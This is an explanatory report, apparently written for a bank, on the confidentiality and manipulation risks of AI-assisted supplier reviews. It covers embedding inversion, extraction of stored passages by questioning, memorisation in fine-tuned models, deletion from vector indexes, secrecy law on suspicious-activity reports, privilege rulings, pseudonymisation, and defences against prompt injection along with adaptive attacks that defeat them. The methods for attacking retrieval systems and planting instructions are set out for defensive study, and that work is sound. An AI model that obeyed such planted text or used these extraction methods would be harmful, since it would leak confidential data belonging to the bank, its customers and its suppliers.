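These figures don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023, because the texts and attack settings differed. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

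The sentence "Ostrey reported one of Tavelin's owners to the authorities in 2024." is 67 characters long, which is within the tested range. But the health questions often used stock phrasing, which may have made them easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure recovery of names or numbers separately.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places and 6.2% of organisations from the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. The recovered text as a whole only loosely resembled the original. An attacker would therefore get fragments, but a name and a place may be enough to identify somebody in a bank's investigation.

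The attack recovered almost nothing from the embeddings of real intensive-care notes. Liu and colleagues' survey attributes this to the attack model's difficulty with medical language, not to any protection in the embeddings. Banking files might resist an off-the-shelf attack for the same reason, until someone trains an attack model on banking text. Attackers may not need that training. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method from the same year in which an ordinary language model proposes sentences and the attacker checks them against the embedding model.

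Some defences are weaker than they sound. One multiplies every embedding e by a secret number s. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can cancel this by rescaling each embedding to length one. For any positive s:

(s·e) / ‖s·e‖ = e / ‖e‖

Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings works better. In one study in Liu and colleagues' survey, it cut the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. Ostrey should start with a simpler step and protect embeddings as strictly as the files they came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends separate access rules for the embedding store, an isolated network, and a separately secured table that links embeddings to documents.

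### Drawing out stored passages by asking questions

A user who can't access the database directly can still try to extract its contents by questioning the assistant connected to it. The user types the whole attack, so no document has to contain planted text.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) automated the process. Each question combined an ordinary topic with a command to reproduce the retrieved text. The software tracked which topics the answers covered and chose a different one for the next question. It extracted 574 distinct passages from a store of medical conversations with 250 questions, compared with 445 for the best earlier method. On a store of company emails, 86.4% of questions produced at least one piece of personal data.

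These results come from Llama 2, a model from 2023. The passage counts are also hard to convert into the share of stored text that leaked. The system retrieved three passages per question, or 750 in all, but the paper reports up to 1,182 leaked passages, including repeats, so it presumably counts units smaller than the retrieved passages.

Defences that look for obvious extraction attempts miss subtler questioning. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks against four defences. A filter that rejected suspicious questions blocked most attacks but not IKEA, which asks natural-sounding questions about one topic after another. IKEA mostly obtained paraphrases, not exact copies. Requiring a very close match between question and passage stopped nearly everything but also kept honest users from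 finding what they needed.

A model can leak confidential facts by paraphrasing them. Liu and colleagues tested software that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The software reduced copying of long passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B.

Published success rates for defences deserve some scepticism. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 92% reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 studies tested it against an attacker who could adapt over several questions. Nearly all the researchers tested their own defences.

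Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but a more capable model won't necessarily do so. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the commercial models copied more than the smaller open ones when told to, apparently because they follow instructions better.

How much this matters to Ostrey depends on the search filter. If the filter works, employees can extract only what they are already allowed to read, and the main danger is bulk copying by someone about to leave. The bank can limit the number of questions and look for accounts that ask about unusually many cases. If the filter is missing, or if Ostrey offers suppliers a chatbot that searches the same store, Tavelin could ask the questions itself.

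Tavelin could learn whether a suspicious-activity report exists without extracting a passage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attacks that test whether a particular document is in the store, for instance by asking questions that only that document could answer.

### Prompts, answers, logs and memory

Each question an analyst asks about a confidential report can create more copies of its contents. The prompt may quote the report, the answer may summarise it, and the log may record both along with the retrieved passages. An answer should carry the strictest access label of any document it used, so that a summary of a confidential report isn't stored without access restrictions.

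The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log who asked, which sources the system used and what it returned, without letting the logs become a new leak. These aims conflict if every log entry contains full passages. Ostrey can record only document numbers in the general log and keep the exact text the model received in a separate log with restricted access.

An assistant's memory is convenient for one user working on one case, but risky if a team shares the assistant or the analyst moves from Tavelin's review to a call with Tavelin. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested shared memory in simulation. When the system searched all memories without checking who could see them, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained at least one forbidden item. When it checked permission before ranking the memories, none of 200,000 contexts did. The checks also helped users find more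 of what they were allowed to see, because forbidden items no longer crowded the results.

If a shared conversation link works for anyone who has it, a colleague can forward it outside the company, and the bank's file permissions won't stop the recipients from reading the conversation. The conversation may also contain far more than the answer the analyst meant to share. Ostrey should disable public links and have staff copy the relevant answer into a document with the right label.

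### What happens to a document pasted into a chatbot

Pasting a document into a chatbot doesn't normally let other users retrieve it. The model reads the document as part of its context, and answering a question doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Another user's conversation has a separate context, which doesn't include the document.

What the provider does with the text afterwards depends on the product and the contract:

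| Use of the text | Purpose | Who might see it | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary processing | Produce the answer | The provider's systems, while they handle the request | No |
| Conversation history | Let the user return to the chat | The user, some administrators, anyone with a working shared link | No |
| Abuse monitoring | Detect misuse of the service | The provider's automated checks and sometimes its staff | No |
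| Training | Improve a later model | People who prepare the data, and possibly users of the later model | Yes |

A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still store their prompts to monitor for abuse. The provider's staff, a hacker or a court might then gain access to the stored prompts, though another customer can't get them just by asking the chatbot.

Another user could see the pasted document if the product places it in a shared store or memory, if a fault mixes up accounts, or if someone shares the conversation. Training on the document could also expose it, but only if the later model memorises the text and someone then prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce the text.

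### When a fine-tuned model repeats case files

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ostrey might fine-tune a model on old investigations so that it writes in the bank's style. The training software adjusts the model so that it is more likely to predict each next token in those files. Usually the model learns general patterns, but it can also learn exact wording, which researchers call memorisation.

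Fine-tuning carries a greater risk than the original large-scale training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Privacy* that the original training typically uses each text once, among an enormous number of others. In careful tests, attempts to tell whether a particular text was in that data mostly did no better than guessing, though newer attacks that combine evidence from whole documents do better. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of texts, often several times each, so the same kind of attack works far better.

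If Ostrey fine-tunes a model on 2,000 case files and goes through them three times, an account number that appears once in one file comes up three times in training, while the name of a customer mentioned once in each of 40 files comes up 120 times. Email threads that quote earlier messages add more copies. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but the model can still memorise a rare detail. Larger models also tend to memorise more because they have more parameters to store exact wording.

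To measure the problem, a tester gives the model the beginning of a training file and checks whether it continues with the real text. The strictest tests count only exact copies, and others also accept close ones. Models choose their words partly at random, so Du and colleagues describe newer tests that estimate the probability of a copy. If the chance of an exact continuation is 1% per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

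1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single attempt would probably find nothing, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the file was safe. A low average can also be misleading. If testers can extract only 0.1% of 10,000 files, they can still extract ten files, and one of those might be the report on Tavelin's owner.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation by training only a small set of added parameters, has leaked less than full fine-tuning in tests. Du and colleagues caution that this protection may fail against stronger attacks.

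### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, M the training procedure and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, with ε = 0.1, including one record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. A bank therefore needs to know ε to judge how much protection a vendor's differential privacy provides.

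The usual method of training a model with differential privacy limits each example's influence on the model and adds random noise during training. This can make the model less useful, especially if ε, the limit on privacy loss, is small.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one file and a customer appears in 40 files, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per file weakens to ε = 4 for that customer, which means those files could change the probability of any training result by a factor of up to about 55. The guarantee does not cover documents that the model reads in its context when answering. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a mathematical bound does not measure what a system actually reveals, so Ostrey would need extraction tests too.

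For most compliance work, retrieving old cases is safer than fine-tuning a model on them. Retrieval software can check a user's permission for each passage and stop serving a file after it is deleted. Everyone who uses a fine-tuned model uses the same parameters, and no access filter can block one user from a single case file stored in them.

### Deleting a file from every copy

Retrieval systems may keep files they appear to have deleted. Many use an index called HNSW, which links each embedding to its neighbours. Removing an embedding would mean repairing those links, so the software often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of search results.

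Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 records into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. The index they tested in FAISS, another popular tool, had no delete function. They also recovered names or other identifying details from nine of 50 deleted biographies whose identifying details appeared nowhere in the remaining records.

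The attacker needs access to the raw files, perhaps as an insider or through a badly secured backup. Rebuilding the index without the deleted records removes them from the live system, but older backups still contain them. The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion. This reduced recovery to zero, but the key must be unrecoverable, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on disk.

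| Copy | What deletion requires |
|---|---|
| Extracted text and passages | Delete every passage with the file's document number |
| Embeddings | Rebuild the index, or destroy the encryption key |
| Answers, memos and saved memory | Search for the document number and the names in the file |
| Logs and shared conversations | Delete or expire the entries and revoke the links |
| Backups | Let them expire on a fixed date, or destroy their key |
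| The provider's copies | Request deletion and find out when it takes effect |
| A fine-tuned model | Retrain from a version that never saw the file |

The law may require Ostrey to keep an original file for years, but that is rarely a reason to keep all the other copies as long.

### The order of checks

Ostrey should start with the leaks that need the least effort from anyone:

1. **Filter by permission before searching.** Sign in as an employee without clearance and ask about Tavelin's owner. Neither the answer nor the list of retrieved passages should contain anything from the report. Repeat the test after removing a team from a folder.
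2. **Give each client a separate index.** Do the same for suspicious-activity reports. Check that caches and assistant memory follow the same boundaries.
3. **Delete an invented file and look for it everywhere.** Search the index files, logs, memory and backups directly, because an empty search result proves little.
4. **Set a retention limit for each kind of copy.** Chat history might need weeks, while the record of what the model read may have to last as long as the decision it supported. Have software enforce the dates.
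5. **Fine-tune on secret files only for a need that tests have shown.** First compare the fine-tuned model with retrieval on the same tasks, using invented cases. If fine-tuning is clearly better, remove duplicates and unnecessary identifiers from the real files, run repeated extraction tests, and give the model only to people cleared for everything in its training data.

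## Deciding what to remove from a file and where the model runs

The less Ostrey gives the model, the fewer copies it has to protect and later delete. Before an analyst uploads Tavelin's files, the bank has to decide which files a model may read, what to remove from those files first, and whose computers will run the model. For the suspicious-activity report, much of that decision is set by law.

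### Reports the bank must keep secret

The US rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) bars banks and their employees and agents from disclosing a suspicious-activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists. If someone subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives these reports.

The rule allows disclosure to law enforcement and the bank's supervisors. It also allows some sharing within the bank's corporate group, on which FinCEN has issued guidance. It doesn't mention AI providers or list agents among those who may receive a report. A bank could still argue that the provider is its agent, and that binding agents to secrecy would make little sense if none of them could see reports. But a disclosure can break the rule even if it harms nobody, so Ostrey should keep the report away from outside providers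 unless its lawyers get a clear answer from FinCEN.

The rule doesn't stop a bank from disclosing the transactions and documents behind a report, as long as nobody involved learns that the bank reported them. Ostrey can therefore leave out the report and give the model the payment records that made it suspicious, so the model still gets most of the evidence about Tavelin's owner. Other privacy laws still cover those records, and a folder named "SAR attachments" would reveal that a report exists.

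FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports*, written by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator for its arbitration cases, adds that parties may not reveal that a report has *not* been filed. If a bank could say so whenever it had not filed a report, its refusal to answer would reveal that it had.

In the UK, section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes "tipping off" a crime. The disclosure must be likely to prejudice an investigation and be based on information the person got through work in a regulated business, such as a bank. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. According to Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence*, the Court of Appeal considered part of this offence for the first time in *R v Osmond* (2026) and confirmed its broad reach. In the EU, Article 39 of Directive 2015/849 bars banks from telling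 customers or third parties that they have reported a suspicion.

Unlike the US rule, the UK offence depends on whether a disclosure is likely to cause harm, so an email that alerts Tavelin's owner is a much clearer breach than a copy on a provider's server.

### Personal data in the other files

The owners' passports raise a different set of duties. If Ostrey's Dublin branch runs the review, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and the UK has a similar law. Four of its articles matter most here:

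- **Article 5** limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its purpose. A model that checks whether Tavelin's certificate is current doesn't need the owners' passports.
- **Article 28** covers processors, which are companies that handle personal data on someone else's behalf. The contract must bind the AI provider to Ostrey's documented instructions, require Ostrey's permission for subcontractors, and provide for the return or deletion of the data at the end. A provider that trains its own models on the files for its own purposes is no longer just a processor.
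- **Article 32** requires security that matches the risk, and gives pseudonymisation and encryption as examples.
- **Article 35** requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A system that looks for links between named people and financial crime probably qualifies.

Software can apply the first of these duties automatically. In the triage system that Torres and colleagues designed, the retriever is meant to fetch the smallest set of items a human investigator would want for the decision. It removes near-duplicates and prioritizes current policies over outdated ones. Retrieving fewer passages also leaves fewer places where someone could have planted text.

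Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists three ways such systems break privacy rules. The model repeats an identifier that the software should have masked, logs keep prompts longer than permitted, or the system calls an outside model in a country where the data may not go. Only the first is a mistake by the model, so an impact assessment that examines only the model's answers would miss the other two.

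### Whether a file loses legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In the US, the work-product doctrine also protects material prepared for litigation. Neither would cover most of a supplier review. But the manager's risk memo might quote advice from Ostrey's lawyers, and sending the memo to an AI provider could forfeit the privilege.

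Lawyers usually raise *United States v. Heppner*, but its facts are narrow. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, used a publicly available version of Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers conceded that they had not told him to do so. The FBI seized about 31 documents of these exchanges when it arrested him, and the government asked the court for permission to read them.

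Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that neither doctrine protected the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had not used it to obtain legal advice at his lawyers' direction. He also could not expect confidentiality, because the February 2025 version of the privacy policy said that Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and could disclose data to third parties, including regulators. The judge added that if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he had waived the privilege in it.

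The ruling leaves open what happens when a lawyer directs the work. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent. He also had no reason to consider a business service whose contract forbids training and disclosure.

Other US courts have been more protective of work product:

- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge refused to order a self-represented plaintiff to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes his reason that AI programs "are tools, not persons".
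- In Colorado, Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, held that a self-represented plaintiff could claim the protection too. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a man who had lawyers and acted without them.
- In *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, decided in Florida in October 2026, the court refused to protect a defendant's AI conversations as a whole. Crowell (2026) reports that he may still claim protection for particular documents, with evidence that he prepared each for litigation.

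These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so sharing material with almost any outsider can destroy it. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless an opponent gets the material or becomes likely to get it. The rulings conflict most over whether a person who prepares material without a lawyer's direction gets work-product protection at all.

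A British tribunal has made a broader statement, but it carries less authority. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a case about fake citations, an immigration adviser admitted that he had put client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT. The Upper Tribunal observed that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The tribunal did not need to decide this point to deal with the false citations.

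The wording is also confusing because ChatGPT is not open source, and software that is open source can run entirely inside a bank. The Law Gazette takes the distinction to be between freely accessible services and private ones. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed*, a barrister's guide, Fields argues that what technically happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling. An ordinary upload gives the document to an outside company, which can be a breach of confidence even though nothing is published.

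The tribunal named Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool that could summarise documents "without these risks". A closed tool may avoid making the documents public, but the attacks on Copilot show that it can still leak data.

Ostrey's simplest option is to remove legal advice from the file before the review. If a model has to read that advice, the bank's lawyers should direct the work and approve the service in writing.

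### Four ways to treat one passage

Suppose the internal memo contains this invented passage:

> Marta Lindqvist, born 9 May 1971, owns 60% of Tavelin Payroll. She also controls Corvane Freight, which we reported to the authorities in 2024. Tavelin's ISO 27001 certificate expired on 14 March 2026.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the file | Nothing | Every fact in the passage |
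| Send selected fields | Largest owner's share: 60%. Certificate expiry: 14 March 2026 | The link to Corvane, because no field exists for it |
| Redact | [removed], born [removed], owns 60% of [removed]. She also controls [removed]. [removed]'s ISO 27001 certificate expired on 14 March 2026. | Which company the certificate belongs to |
| Pseudonymise | PERSON_1, born DATE_1, owns 60% of COMPANY_1. She also controls COMPANY_2. COMPANY_1's ISO 27001 certificate expired on 14 March 2026. | Whatever the model could have worked out from the real names |

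All four versions omit the words about the 2024 report and leave no placeholder. Putting "[removed]" after "Corvane Freight, which" would prompt readers to guess what was cut, and a token such as REPORT_1 would confirm that a report exists.

Sending only selected fields reveals the least of the three versions that send anything. It also protects better against planted text, because a field that accepts only a date can carry a false date but not a paragraph of instructions. This works well for questionnaires, where ordinary code can copy each answer from a fixed place. In a memo, someone has to find the facts before they can be copied, and a language model would have to read the whole file to do that.

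Pseudonymisation suits free text, because it removes names but preserves who owns what. At Ostrey it would work like this:

1. **Delete any mention of the report.** Someone with clearance does this by hand, unless the bank already keeps such remarks in a separate file.
2. **Find the identifiers.** Software searches for names and numbers already in the bank's records, then runs a trained detector to find others.
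3. **Replace each with a token.** Marta Lindqvist becomes PERSON_1 throughout the case. The software should assign tokens arbitrarily and not calculate them from the original. There are only a billion possible nine-digit passport numbers, so an attacker who knew the formula could try them all in seconds.
4. **Store the key separately.** The key is a table that pairs each token with the original, such as PERSON_1 with Marta Lindqvist. Neither the model nor its provider can reach it.
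5. **Send the text and get the answer.** The model might write: "PERSON_1 owns most of COMPANY_1, whose certificate has expired."
6. **Restore the names.** Ordinary code looks up each token and shows the analyst: "Marta Lindqvist owns most of Tavelin Payroll, whose certificate has expired." If the answer contains a token that the bank never issued, such as PERSON_7, the code flags an error.

The bank's software should replace placeholders such as PERSON_1 with real names only on the screen of someone authorized to see them. If it also restored names in outgoing emails or web addresses, an attacker could plant text instructing the model to include PERSON_1 in a message, and the software would insert the real name.

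A black rectangle drawn over a name in a PDF hides it from a person, but the characters may still be in the file. If they are, extraction software will pass them to the model, so redaction software has to delete the characters themselves. Ostrey can check a redacted file by extracting its text again and searching for the names it meant to remove.

Sanctions checks need the real name and date of birth. Ordinary screening software can run the checks inside the bank and give the model only the result.

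### Names the software misses, and people it still reveals

Suppose a detector finds 99% of identifiers, and a file contains 50. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

That rate is invented, and Ostrey can't safely use one measured elsewhere. Two of the best-known public test collections consist of American hospital notes and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, neither of which looks much like a supplier file. The bank should mark the identifiers in a sample of its own files by hand and count how many the software misses. Even if the detector finds all of 1,000 marked identifiers, the true miss rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, which would leave at least one identifier undetected in about 14% of files that contain 50.

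A single missed identifier can reveal who a placeholder stands for. If the software replaces 19 instances of "Marta Lindqvist" with PERSON_1 but misses "mlindqvist" in an email address beside one of them, a reader can connect every statement about PERSON_1 to her. After the detector runs, the software should search the whole file again for parts and variants of each name it found. A person should check the headers, signatures and file names, where fragments often remain.

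A file can still reveal who it is about after every name is removed. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex could uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. At either rate, leaving that combination in a file is too risky.

Companies are often easier to identify than people, because public registers describe them in detail. Suppose a register lists five million companies, of which one in 1,000 handles payroll. If one in 100 of those is in the right city and one in 20 of the remainder began in the right year, the search has narrowed to:

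5,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 20 = 2.5 companies

An exact ownership share of 60% would probably be enough to identify which one it is. Ostrey could send "majority owner" instead, and the model's answer about the certificate would be just as good.

Whether pseudonymised data count as personal data depends on who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that they may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. They remain personal data for Ostrey, which keeps the key, so its duties under the GDPR still apply.

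### What removal does to the answer

Removing details can make a review worse without any visible error. If software replaces both owners' names with "[removed]", the model may treat them as one person. If it replaces the certificate's expiry date with "DATE_2", the model can't tell whether the certificate is current. Dates of birth usually matter less to a risk rating, so it may be fine to replace them with age bands or remove them entirely.

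The only reliable way to find out whether removing details from a file changes the model's assessment is to run old cases twice, once with the original text and once with the reduced version, and compare the ratings and the cited reasons. The bank can do this on a machine it controls so that the test doesn't leak the confidential details. Differences in either direction are informative. For example, a model that rates a company lower once its country is removed may have been relying on the country too heavily.

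In a related method, Torres and colleagues changed or removed a fact and checked whether the recommendation and the reasons changed sensibly. Their system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this test, using synthetic cases. If a model doesn't always react properly to a missing fact, an unchanged rating may mean that the fact was unnecessary or that the model failed to respond to its absence. Ostrey should therefore look at a whole set of cases before it permanently drops a field.

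### Who can read the file

A model normally needs readable text, wherever it runs. Encryption protects a file on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but the provider's software decrypts it to produce an answer. The options for where to run the model differ mainly in who controls the software that decrypts the file. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the bank can run one on its own machines.

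| Where the model runs | Who could read the file | What rests on contract | What technology enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The provider and anyone its privacy policy permits | Nearly everything, on terms the provider writes | Encryption in transit |
| Business service with retention limits | The provider's systems, and its staff in cases the contract allows | No training, timely deletion, limits on staff access | Encryption in transit and on disk, separation between customers |
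| Private cloud, in the bank's own account | The bank's administrators; the cloud company, if it bypassed its own controls | The cloud company's promise not to look | Access rights and network limits that the bank sets |
| Open-weight model on the bank's own machines | The bank's administrators and support contractors | Little beyond the support contracts | The bank's own access rights and network limits |
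| Confidential computing | The approved software, and whoever can change it | The operator's handling of anything that leaves the protected area | Encrypted memory, and a check on the software before data arrive |

In confidential computing, the processor keeps the model's working memory encrypted, so that even the cloud company's administrators can't ordinarily read it. Before sending a file, the bank's computer requests a signed fingerprint of the software the processor has loaded. If the fingerprint matches the version the bank approved, the bank releases the key that decrypts the file. The bank can therefore check part of what it would otherwise have to trust the cloud company to do.

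The bank still has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software, which could write the file to an ordinary log. Researchers with physical access to a server have also broken such protections. The protections don't help against planted text, because the model reads it the same way inside encrypted memory.

A product's name doesn't show which row of the table applies, because many providers offer public and enterprise versions of the same tool with very different data terms (Goodwin, 2026). Terms also change, and Rakoff relied on a particular dated version of a policy. Ostrey should save the terms in force when it starts using a service and check them again at each renewal. It should also find out whether its staff are signed in to the business version.

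### Which promises to get in writing

*Morgan v. V2X* offers a usable minimum. Both sides were using AI, and they disagreed about what to do with the employer's confidential documents. The plaintiff proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not let the provider train on the data or have people review it. Dominguez Braswell found that too weak, because it mostly addressed intruders and not what widely available AI providers themselves do with data. She allowed confidential files to go only to a provider whose contract:

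- forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids disclosure to third parties, except where the service can't work without it, and then binds them to equal protection;
- lets the user have all confidential information deleted on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI tools. Losing those tools is a serious handicap for someone suing without a lawyer, but not for a bank.

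A contract can promise deletion that the customer cannot verify. Robinson (2026) describes such a case in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to the folder. The court's order required anyone to certify certain safeguards, including deletion, before submitting such files to an AI tool. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing.

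On 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had a business-level account, yet he told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". A bank that signs a similar undertaking would face the same difficulty, unless its provider gives it audit evidence or the files never leave its own machines.

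The ruling interprets one court order, and a party can still object to the district judge. But Ostrey has a similar problem with Tavelin's audit report, which it received under an agreement not to share it. If an analyst connects an agent to the folder, Tavelin's lawyers could call that sharing, even though nobody uploaded the report manually. The bank should ask suppliers for written permission to use named AI services and let them request a review without AI.

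Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, reports that a court barred the use of public AI tools on anything the parties exchanged in discovery, whether confidential or not. Smith writes for Everlaw, a vendor of legal software with its own AI tools, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction between public and closed tools. The case gives Ostrey a reason to check whether a file came from a lawsuit before sending it anywhere.

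### Whether an in-house model is easier to mislead

Running a model in-house keeps files away from a provider, but it may make the findings easier to manipulate. In the Purdue experiment, attacks succeeded far more often against three small open models than against two commercial ones. From the averages alone, a bank might conclude that it must choose between secrecy and accuracy.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. All three open models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and it didn't test the large open-weight models that a bank could run on its own servers. The commercial models also differed greatly from each other. Size and training could both explain these results, and where a model runs has no obvious effect on whether it treats a planted sentence as true.

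Hosting does affect the software around the model. A bank that runs its own model can choose how to extract text from PDFs, a choice that Liu and Ming found to matter more than which model is used. It can also keep one version of the model for as long as it likes. Zhou warns that providers' updates can change a system's behaviour after it has passed its tests, with no visible change in the customer's own software. But the bank has to add its own filters and decide when to replace an ageing model.

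Ostrey should therefore test the models it might use, including at least one large open-weight model, on the same invented supplier files with the same extraction software. If a commercial model proves much harder to mislead, the bank can divide the work by file. Tavelin's questionnaire is the most likely place for planted text and contains none of the bank's secrets, so the bank can send it to the commercial model under a business contract, with Tavelin's permission. The internal memo can stay with a model that runs on the bank's own machines and never reads the supplier's files, and the suspicious-activity report can stay with the few people cleared for it.

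An analyst with the right clearance then combines the results. This takes longer, and because no model reads both the questionnaire and the memo, she has to notice any contradiction between them herself. The in-house model could still be exposed to outside text if the manager pasted Tavelin's sales material into the memo. But even if that material contained a planted instruction, the model could draw only on the text it can read and would have no way to send any of it to Tavelin.

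## How far model training and injection filters reduce the risk

Wherever Ostrey runs its models, one of them has to read Tavelin's questionnaire. The bank can make that model harder to mislead without redesigning the review. It can mark the supplier's text as data, choose a model trained to resist planted instructions, and screen the model's inputs and outputs. These measures lower the attack success rate, sometimes by a lot, but how much they help with a supplier's file is less clear because most published tests measure something else.

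### Marking document text as data

The simplest way to mark passages is to wrap each one in tags and tell the model to treat everything between them as information. If the tags never change, a supplier can type the closing tag into the questionnaire, and whatever follows will seem to be outside the tags. Software can prevent this by generating a random tag for each request.

In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed stronger forms, called spotlighting. Datamarking puts an unusual character between all the words of a document, which marks the whole passage instead of only its edges. Encoding converts the document into a scheme such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads, so a planted command looks nothing like a request from the analyst. In their tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

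Encoding suits only capable models, because a weaker one may decode a digit wrongly and so corrupt an account number. All forms of marking also depend on the model treating marked text as information rather than instructions, and Ye and colleagues' work on role tags suggests that the style of a passage can outweigh its label. Marks also show only where a sentence came from, not whether it is true. If a planted sentence gives a false expiry date of 2029 for Tavelin's certificate, the model can treat it as information, as instructed, and still report the wrong date.

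### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to give some sources more authority than others, which they call an instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a method in 2024:

1. The developer writes examples that contain instructions from several sources. The operator ranks above the user, and the user ranks above documents and tool results.
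2. In some examples the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher one, such as a request to answer in French. The correct response follows it.
3. In others the two conflict. The correct response is the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.
4. Training makes the correct responses more likely.

It is hard for the model to recognise when an instruction in Tavelin's text conflicts with what the analyst wants. She would want it to follow "See Annex B for the current certificate." But "Disregard the certificate on page 31, which we have replaced" may or may not be honest, and the wording is the same either way. The analyst can also give Tavelin's text her own authority by accident, if she pastes a paragraph of its email into her question.

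### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on ones that have succeeded against it. People used to write most of these attacks, which limited how many a developer could collect. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to write them automatically. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker is rewarded for injections that work and has to find new ones as the defending model improves. OpenAI says it built the attacker partly because its latest models already scored too high on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to measure much further improvement.

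A model trained against an attacker learns from the attacks that attacker finds. If the same attacker then supplies the test, the model may score well partly because it has seen similar attacks in training.

False facts are harder to train against. A developer would have to build training scenarios in which accepting a planted false date counts as a failure, and it isn't obvious what the model should learn from them. If it learns to distrust corrections, it will misread the many genuine ones in compliance files.

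### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores how likely a text is to be an attack. Ostrey could run one on each passage before the main model reads it and another on each answer. It would then choose a score threshold, and a lower one would catch more attacks but also delay more legitimate contracts.

An input classifier is weakest against text that doesn't look like an attack. PromptGuard caught about a quarter of the injected files in *CrackedPDFs* when given only their extracted text. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier because it seemed to address a human reader. If the software has to screen a long report in pieces, an instruction split between two pieces may also look harmless in each.

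Output screening can use a classifier too, or ordinary code that searches the answer for listed strings. Planted text can't make this code ignore a match, but the code finds only the strings on its list.

### Why defences that passed their tests later failed

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content its developer forbids). The defences included text marking, special training and filters. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

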